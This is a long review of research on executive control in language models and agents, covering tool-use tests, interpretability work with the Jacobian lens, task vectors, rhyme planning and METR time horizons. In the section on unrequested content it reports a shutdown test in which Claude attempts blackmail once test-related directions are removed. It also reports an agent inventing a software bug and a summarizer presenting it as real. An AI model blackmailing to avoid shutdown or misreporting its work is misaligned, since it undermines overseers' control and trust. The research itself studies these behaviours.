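In two other kinds of work, Ye varied the wording on purpose. One version described the tool groups as parts of a single service, each returning different information, and the other as rival providers of the same report. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn in the first version and an average of 1.15 in the second. That is a reasonable response to the descriptions, since a complete answer would require every source if each held a different piece of it.

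The rival wording made agents use fewer storage groups in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs, but it did not always help them find the right one. Gemini went from using about 3.5 groups per turn to 1.2 and mostly settled on a group that didn't work. A description can therefore make an agent look more decisive without improving its response to feedback.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues think researchers should test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a bare model may perform differently from the product people use. They also point out that human brains have specialized parts too.

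They admit that, awkwardly, a model would then count as more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues recommend at least giving the human comparison group the same tools.

Other researchers put more weight on what the model itself lacks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) score AI systems on ten human abilities and single out long-term memory storage as a critical deficit. Park wants a memory that works directly on a network's internal representations. Park counts tracking a changing situation as evidence of such memory only if the agent does not write the situation down, because following written notes could be a chain of automatic responses.

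Park's condition suits a test of memory but leaves out too much for a test of executive control. A person who keeps a notebook still has to decide what to write and when to look at it, and those decisions are part of control. A more useful criterion is whether the model or the software makes each decision.

Hu and colleagues kept the harness fixed and changed the model on four of their tasks. In a system that retrieves text by keyword, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini raised the average score only from 38.8 to 40.2. In MIRIX, a commercial system in which the model manages memory over several rounds, the same replacement raised the average from 15.9 to 25.6. The choice of model mattered more in MIRIX, where the model had more decisions to make, although MIRIX still scored lower than the keyword system.

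Wu and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the same model and changing the harness. They gave GPT-5.4 mini the records that contained the answers to their questions. It answered 65 percent correctly when it read the records directly, and 90 percent when it could search them as files in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. The comparison isn't clean, because the model also reasoned for longer in Codex and some records were too long for its context window. Without Codex, it scored 86 percent when it was given short extracts that people had marked as relevant, plus notes. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model the right text. Codex let the model choose that text itself, by deciding what to search for and which files to open.

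Ye repeated the tool test in a second harness, pi, with four runs for each of three models. DeepSeek again missed the working group on about three-quarters of its turns after each change to a new group. GPT-5.5 never missed it and again made many extra calls. These tendencies seem to come from the models, since they appeared in both harnesses and differed between models in the same harness. But they are not fixed, because a few sentences of policy changed both in the first harness.

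## Internal evidence that models hold and steer unspoken content

An agent that stops calling a broken tool may be following a rule it represents internally, or it may only be reacting to the latest failure message. Its calls look the same in both cases, so researchers have to test for the fifth mark of control, internal cause, by changing the model's activations.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to find internal evidence that models hold and steer unspoken content. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel and broadcasts a small selection of information to all of them. People can talk about the broadcast information,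 hold it in mind and reason with it. Executive control in a model would need something similar, because a goal can direct other processes only if they have access to it.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The researchers looked for information that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has four steps:

1. Run the model on an ordinary text and pick a layer and a token.
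2. Calculate how a tiny change to the activations there would change the activations in the final layer, at that token and at every later one. These effects form a table called a Jacobian. If raising one number by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2.
3. Average the tables over many tokens and 1,000 texts, which gives one table per layer.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by the averaged table and convert the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as the model itself does after its last layer.

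In symbols:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h(layer, t) is the list of activations at a given layer and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts separates an activation's general effects from those that depend on one text. In a passage about spiders, for example, an activation might make "eight" more likely only because the next sentence is about legs. Such effects mostly cancel out in the average, leaving the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

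The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the model's activations. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. It accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and just give the next token in the last few, so the experiments focus on the layers between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the model.

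Researchers can also use the directions to change what the model represents. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of the "ant" direction. A swap gives it 1 unit of spider and 5 of ant and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Replacing one unspoken concept with another

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was near the top of the lens readout just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby." The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words, so this result is not very surprising. It is more surprising that the same directions also carry reasoning steps the model never writes down.

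One prompt was a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout at the middle layers. Replacing spider with ant inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 54 percent of trials for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

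The spider direction might contain a little of the answer "8," in which case the swap would not show that the model uses an intermediate step. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The swaps of intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than the answer swaps, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer.

The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. They estimated each unspoken concept's representation without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers also stopped it from influencing the J-space.

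The same swap can affect several kinds of question. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. These results support broad access to a shared concept well for countries, but much less for the other categories.

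The experiment closest to executive control involved a choice between A and B. The model read that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and that it should consider whether to repeat it or switch. The readout contained words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging the directions for these words reversed the choice in both versions. This is evidence that an internal state representing a strategy caused the model to stay or switch, which card-sorting scores cannot show. But the experiment used only one pair of prompts, and the prompts named both strategies.

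### What survives without the J-space

Psychologists distinguish habits from controlled behavior partly by what people can still do when control fails. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division in Sonnet 4.5 by showing it eight passages in various languages and swapping the language represented in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often across these tasks, so the presence of a concept does not show that the model is using it.

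The researchers found a similar split with line lengths. A model that continues a text with regular line breaks must track how many characters it has written. On 11 such passages, the count was almost absent from the J-space while the model continued the text, and swapping numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count, it entered the J-space. In one case the answer was 46, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed it to 65.

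Removing the ten most active J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was already likely to output next, left most ordinary text prediction intact. The effects on specific tasks varied widely.

| Little change, even with the strongest removal | Fell well below the score of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with free answers |
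| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarizing a passage |
| Classifying sentiment | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Questions with an unspoken intermediate step |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

This resembles the small system built by Moskovitz and colleagues, which kept its habits after they removed the network that could override those habits. But the division between automatic and controlled tasks is not clean. The model failed at trivia questions, which often require only a single fact, but could still answer multiple-choice questions. In every task in the left column, the model chooses among a few options or copies something from the text, so the removal may partly have damaged its ability to produce an answer from scratch. The swaps are stronger evidence than the removals because they lead to a particular predicted answer,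 whereas general damage would only cause errors.

Performance on arithmetic word problems also dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that written reasoning can replace some of the J-space's storage, which may help explain why writing improved scores so much on some of the psychological tests.

### Holding a concept in mind, or trying not to

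The researchers next told models to concentrate on one thing while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When they told models to think about citrus fruits, "orange" appeared in the readout partway through the word "crookedly." When they told models to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven." Neither task showed up in the copied sentence.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as Claude controlling its J-space on request. But in a control condition reported in the paper's appendix, mentioning the concept without any instruction put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Much of the apparent control may therefore be priming, in which a word activates its own concept.

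Telling a model not to think about a concept left it in the J-space about as often as merely mentioning it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often in every model. This is better evidence that models can steer what is in the J-space, because the word alone would prime the concept equally in both conditions.

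In a related test, the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" became more prominent in the J-space, but a separate measure of how the model represented the code, taken outside the J-space, hardly changed. That measure did change when the code was actually Python. The instruction changed what the model could report or reason with, but not its basic reading of the code.

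Models could also hold two unrelated concepts at once with little loss. Combining a concept with mental arithmetic was harder. The concept and the arithmetic rarely appeared at the same token, and the share of trials in which the arithmetic answer reached the top of the readout fell from 95 to 72 percent. People also show interference between demanding tasks, although the interference here was modest.

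When Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about each of 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the readout on 93 percent of trials and "damn" on 82 percent. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. In the version of the model before post-training, the figures were 17 and 30 percent. Anthropic suggests that Claude notices its own lapse. The paper's interpretation is more cautious, because the words could be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Suppression failed on nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with.

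The best test of suppression used a task in which the concept could affect the answer. In one example, the model read a sentence that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told to name either the country described or a different one. The test used 63 such items that the model normally handled well. Removing the direction for the implied concept (here, France) from the early part of the J-space's range of layers barely affected the model's ability to name it, but made the model about five times as likely to give the forbidden answer when told to avoid it. Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

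This is good evidence of an internal cause for override, because the model became worse at suppressing a strongly suggested answer even though the text stayed the same. It doesn't identify a mechanism that suppresses the answer. The early representation of France may only supply another process with the answer to avoid, in which case removing it would leave that process intact but without a target.

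### Why a prompted thought is weaker evidence

A model that represents citrus fruits when told to think about them is still following a prompt, which doesn't by itself rule out control. But the model can copy the sentence perfectly whether or not "orange" is active, so the task doesn't require that representation to override a habit or a nearby cue.

A model may also not need to carry the thought of "orange" from one token to the next. The instruction stays in the context window, so the model might retrieve "orange" again at every token of the copied sentence.

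*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An et al., 2025) used feedback instead of explicitly asking the model to think about something. It adapted neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. A prompt showed the model example sentences, each labeled by how strongly it had activated a chosen direction inside the model. The model then had to predict the label for a new sentence or shift its own activations toward a given label. All the feedback was in the prompt, and the model's weights did not change.

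Models learned to report and shift their activations, and did better with more examples, with directions that had a clear meaning, and with directions that explained more of the variation in their activations. They could do this for only a small part of their internal activity, which fits the small size of the J-space. But a model could predict many of the labels from the meaning of the sentences, without monitoring its activations. In the control task, a model that writes its own sentence can shift its activations just by changing the topic. The stricter version supplies the sentence, so only the internal processing can vary.

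*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) avoided the problem of readable clues by adding a concept directly to the activations. Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the most effective layer and strength, and almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been injected. Lindsey also asked models to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence. The word's representation was stronger than when models were told not to think about it, and promising a reward for thinking about it had a similar effect to a direct instruction.

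Gurnee and colleagues got a higher success rate with a variant of the injection test, in which the model named the concept in more than half of trials. Their version was easier in one respect, because the researchers had already written the start of the model's answer, which claimed that it had detected a thought, so the model had to identify the thought but did not have to notice it. Disabling the 1 percent of attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) that were best at passing J-space content between tokens cut the reporting rate from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. These results show that models have some access to their internal states, but an ability that works one time in five would be a poor way for an agent to monitor its own goals.

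### Whether the J-space is a workspace

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), several outside experts invited by Anthropic broadly accept the comparison with the brain but disagree about how far it goes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but have reservations, mainly about competition and recurrence.

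In the brain, information seems to enter the workspace all at once or not at all, pushing other content out. At the neuroscientists' suggestion, the Anthropic team looked for signs of this in the model. When they gave it a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the blend, but from about 38 percent of the way through the layers, the activations settled sharply on one country. As the model read long lists of unrelated words, its J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, and one or two at any single layer. These findings suggest limited capacity and some competition, though it is unclear whether the limits work like those in people.

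Recurrence lets activity loop back and sustain itself, so a person can keep a thought going without saying it. A transformer has no such loop within a single pass through its layers, so Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing whether the J-space helps bridge a delay. In a preliminary version of the test, the first word of a sequence determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing the J-space made predictions of the last word worse when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. Fuller results could make this good evidence about persistence.

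In a separate commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream, in which the current contents would influence what enters next. They find strong evidence for a set but inconclusive evidence for a stream. This matters for executive control because a goal has to influence which information the model uses next. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism that selects what enters the J-space, so their results are better evidence of something like working memory than of a controller that manages it.

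The lens also has trouble with complex goals because it can name only single-token concepts and doesn't show how they are related. In the billing example, a readout might contain "edit," "settings" and "not," which would make it hard to tell a ban on editing settings.py from a request to edit only that file. The researchers have experimental extensions for longer phrases, but these need more computation or are less reliable. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience, and none of the results settles the question.

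Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third response, also published as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. He was persuaded that models store intermediate results in a shared space and declined to judge whether it resembles a workspace in the brain. He and his collaborators reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. On some questions, however, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well, so Qwen may have answered those by combining clues in parallel instead of reasoning in steps.

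Other reproductions followed, since the method takes little compute and works fairly well with as few as ten texts. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online demonstration, shows "spiders" at the top of the readout when a Qwen model answers the question about legs. *JLence* reimplements the method for four Qwen and Gemma models small enough to run on a laptop. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a much older and weaker model. GPT-2 may have no such space, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how small a model can be and still have one.

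### Unspoken content that nobody asked for

Content that the model was not instructed to hold is more useful for judging whether it steers itself. Gurnee and colleagues found such content in a test where Sonnet 4.5 has the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words connected with tests and fiction, it did so in 13.

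The removal also reduced how often the model wrote that the situation was a test, from 71 to 3 percent of runs. Nanda objects that the intervention may have worked mainly by stopping the model from writing this, since what a model writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of an unspoken belief from the effect of a written one.

A training experiment with Haiku 4.5 avoids that problem. The researchers took partly finished tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without the question. In one test, the model had to summarize the progress of an agent that had invented a software bug after failing to find a real one. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing 176 directions for words connected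 with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but didn't change the untrained model's score.

The prompt contained no reminder of the principles, and the model did not write out any reflection, so neither can explain the improvement. This is some of the clearest evidence in the paper of an internal cause, and it also shows that such a cause can be a trained disposition. The model learned the principles in training, and they became active in suitable situations, which is different from adopting a new goal and maintaining it during a task.

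Unrequested content doesn't always affect behavior, either. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had earlier rejected. Immediately afterward, the word "BUT" became much more prominent in the J-space than when the answer matched the model's preference. The model had registered a conflict between its preference and the text, yet in 88 percent of cases it went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and it never returned to its original choice.

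## Internal evidence of task settings and plans made in advance

The experiments on unspoken content mostly tracked single concepts, such as "spider" or "Spanish." Control also requires a representation of the task, because the right response to an input depends on the task. Given the word "big," a model might have to translate it, capitalize it or name its opposite. If a model has an internal setting for its current task, researchers should be able to copy it into the model's processing of a different text and get the model to do the same task there.

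### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Two research groups did this in 2023, using tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave a model prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and recorded the activation at the last arrow, in a layer partway through the model. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with the recorded one. The recorded activation probably did not contain the right answer, "Yellow," because it came from a prompt about the color of a plum.

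On 18 simple tasks, models given a recorded activation in place of examples kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20 percent. Hendel and colleagues call the recorded activation a task vector.

They also tested a vector that conflicted with the prompt. When all the examples in the prompt showed the next letter of the alphabet (a → b) but the vector came from a capitalization task (a → A), the model followed the vector and capitalized the letter 77 percent of the time.

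Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. For antonyms, the method works like this:

1. Give the model many prompts such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers ("hot → down, up → cold") so that the examples no longer demonstrate a task.
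3. Run the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.16, that head scores 0.06.
4. Select the heads with the highest scores across many tasks and add up their average outputs for antonyms. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add this vector to the model's activations, about a third of the way through the layers, while it reads "big →" with no examples.

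In GPT-J, a small open-weight model, the vector came from only 10 of 448 attention heads. The table shows how often GPT-J did the task with and without the vector. The first two rows are averages over six tasks, and the last two cover only the antonym task.

| What the model read | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| A single word and no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
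| "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last row is the most striking because the model gave an antonym about half the time when the sentence called for a synonym. But in the sentence tests, the researchers added the vector again at every new token, so the results show that the setting can direct behavior while it is present. They do not show whether a model can maintain it without help.

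*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers studied it through features, which are interpretable units found by training a second network to imitate part of the model. They suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the model then gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, so the swap is a rather forceful way to test how the model ordinarily works.

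### Doubts about a single task setting

Later work questions how much of a task one vector can represent. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In their simplified transformer, one example can teach only a mapping W that turns every input into a multiple of the same list of numbers. Such a mapping cannot handle most tasks that run in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter (a → A, but B → b). If x and y stand for the two forms of a letter, the task requires

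Wx = y and Wy = x

Both x and y must then be multiples of the same list, so y = cx for some number c. Substituting this gives

x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

so c is 1 or −1. The mapping can therefore only copy its input or reverse its sign.

Tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fit this prediction. The vector worked for capitalizing letters (91 percent) and for lowercasing them (99 percent). On the two-way task, accuracy was 100 percent with examples but 55 percent with the vector, about what guessing the case would give. The vector did much better on copying and on antonyms, which roughly correspond to c = 1 and c = −1. Antonyms, which are often used to demonstrate the method, are therefore an unusually easy case for it.

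Fixed vectors also do badly on problems that take several steps. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, explain why by splitting each attention head's output into two parts:

output = w × (output without the examples) + b

Here w is the share of the head's attention that goes to text other than the examples, and b is what the head takes from the examples. If 30 percent of the head's attention goes to the examples, w is 0.7. The first part changes with the question the model is answering, so the effect of the examples does too. Adding a fixed vector doesn't capture this change.

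Xiong and colleagues saved average values of w and b throughout the model and applied them to new questions given without the examples. Overall, this worked better than four earlier methods on eight tasks, including mathematics problems. Only a few combinations of layer and token mattered much, and they differed from task to task. Models seem to have internal task settings, but they don't seem to keep the current task in one central place.

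### Gates in a small transformer

Control also involves deciding when to change what is in memory. Many theories of working memory attribute this to gates. An input gate lets new information replace one item without disturbing the others, and an output gate selects the item to use now. For example, if slot 1 holds A, slot 2 holds B, and an instruction then puts C in slot 1, a person whose gates work properly can report C for slot 1 and still report B for slot 2.

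*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) trained a simple attention-only transformer on a task modeled on a test of human working memory. During training, its attention specialized in ways that mirrored both input and output gating, although the network had no built-in gates.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim by Patel and colleagues that transformer attention is fundamentally unable to provide real control. We can infer much less from it about large language models, because the small network was trained on one task that it could hardly do well without selective updating, while that skill only occasionally helps predict ordinary text. If large models have learned similar gates, their many false alarms on the n-back test suggest that the gates don't work reliably.

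### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A task setting specifies what kind of answer a model should give, while a plan specifies something it will write later. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because a model could either look for a rhyme when it reaches the last word, or choose the rhyme first and write the line to end on it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words "like a" also disappeared, so the planned word had influenced the words before it as well as the ending.

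The researchers could also insert a plan. One poem began with the moon casting its gentle light, and the model's own second line ended in "night." When they added a feature for "green," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In a random sample of 25 poems, lines ended with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line-break token.

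This is good evidence of an internal cause, because the word "rabbit" was not in the text when it began to shape the line. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some planned words, or the model may often write without planning ahead.

### How common planning is

Three later studies changed activations at the line break in open-weight models: *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) and *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026).

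| Study | Models | Did a change at the line break change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters | Clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion | Only in Gemma 3 27B, in up to 63% of lines |
| Jacopin | Four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion | No, in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 with no change |

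Maar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that planning is universal, because they could change the rhyme in every model by intervening at the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence, because the next line has to rhyme with that word. The same intervention would also change the rhyme in a model that did not plan ahead and used that word only when producing the rhyme.

Ma and Rui found this pattern in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models they tested. Changing the activation at the rhyme word redirected the rhyme, but changing it at the line break had almost no effect, even though a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the line-break activations. Studies that only read activations can therefore easily overstate how much a model plans.

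When Jacopin activated a rhyme word's features at the line break, the models nearly always wrote that word as the first word of the new line instead of planning to end the line with it. The rhyme at the end stayed the same. He regards this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation, because his models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Planning a rhyme should also affect the words that lead up to it. To test this, Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the same model to fill in the missing final word. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that they had chosen the earlier words in the line to lead to it.

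Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found little sign that a planned rhyme shapes the words before it in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they steered the models toward a new rhyme, the models were no more likely to produce it at the end of a line written under steering than at the end of the original line. But the steering stayed on while the models chose the last word, which could have hidden a small effect of the earlier words. The test used by Maar and colleagues seems more sensitive, because the models chose the last word from the line alone.

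Evidence for very short plans is stronger. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is," where "an" is right only if the next word is something like "accountant." The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, while the smallest models always wrote "a." Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely but hardly affected sentences that needed "a," the more common word. The plan mattered most when the model had to override a default. This is a small case of override with a known internal cause, but the plan extends only one word ahead.

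Plans in computer code can be slightly longer. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, which improvised its answer to the carrot couplet but sometimes planned on programming problems, even switching between planning and improvising within one program. In a problem about sorting pairs by their second item, a feature for the "1" that would select that item was active several tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket too soon and the program failed its test.

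These abilities do not appear to come from one general planner. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering a rhyme in four examples. The heads that carried rhymes contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe a collection of separate skills, each learned where it helped predict text. Executive control in people is more general, since the same processes serve many tasks.

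### Signals before a change of category

All these plans concern what to write next, but Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, looked for signals of when to change direction. They used a standard psychological task, naming as many animals as possible. People tend to name several animals of one kind, such as farm animals, before switching to another. The five models in the study, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, did the same.

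The researchers used the Jacobian lens to count how many animals from the current category were active inside the model but not yet named. As that number fell, the model became more likely to switch categories. Words for the next category, such as "water," also became more active before the model named its first animal from that category.

The researchers then looked for a general signal of switching. They trained a classifier on some categories and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by recognizing particular animals. In Gemma 2 9B, when given one moment just before a switch and one with no switch coming, the classifier correctly picked the moment before the switch about 72 percent of the time. Pushing the activations in the direction of this signal raised the share of animals that began a new category from 29 to 70 percent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 7 percent.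 Random pushes of the same size had much less effect in the most responsive layers, although the results varied by model and layer.

This is causal evidence about switches that the prompt did not ask for, but the intervention may have changed more than their timing. In a sample list written with switching suppressed, the model repeatedly named cows and goats, although the instructions asked for different animals. That looks like perseveration, but the intervention could also have damaged the model's record of what it had already named. Switching when a category runs out is also easier than dropping a rule after negative feedback, because the remaining animals in that category are already less likely to come next.

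### Why long-lasting goals are harder to trace

None of these experiments follows a goal through a long agent run. Most involve a single answer or one line of verse, and the animal lists stopped at 200 tokens. The methods also depend on knowing what to look for. Researchers can search the activations for "rabbit" because they know the line might end with it. But if an agent's goal is to leave settings.py unedited, it can succeed without writing any particular word that they could search for.

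Hanna and Ameisen suggest a way around this, which they leave to future work. Researchers could first find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and then trace its causes backward as they now do for a word. In the billing example, the action would be looking for a repair elsewhere after reading the error message, and the trace would have to lead back through fifty steps of other material to the ban.

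## What long runs by working agents show

Agents now finish projects that take many thousands of steps, although nobody has yet traced a goal through fifty steps inside a model. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and produced a complete, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That is hard to reconcile with the laboratory tests, in which models lost a running total within 15 turns or kept calling tools that had stopped working. Part of the gap is due to many of those tests using older models, from 2024 and 2025. Working agents also get help that most of the tests didn't provide, such as shared plans, automatic checks and people who step in.

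### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures long tasks with the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of software tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
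2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, 50 percent for a four-hour task and 20 percent for a 16-hour task.

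A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they look up less and often write code in one go. A task that takes a person five hours may therefore take an agent only a few steps and require little persistence. Success also depends on the kind of task. On tasks close to its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

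METR tries to choose long tasks whose parts depend on one another, so a thousand one-hour math problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only if you know what you have already tried. This requires both executive control and debugging skill, and the score combines the two.

Estimates for the newest models are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, zeroshotpress' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives METR's original figure as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR later revised its estimates, and in March 2026 it reported that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements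 above 16 hours were unreliable. One reason is that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the task set introduced in January.

The trend is more secure than the individual figures. METR's January analysis put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same advance for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes,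 so going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

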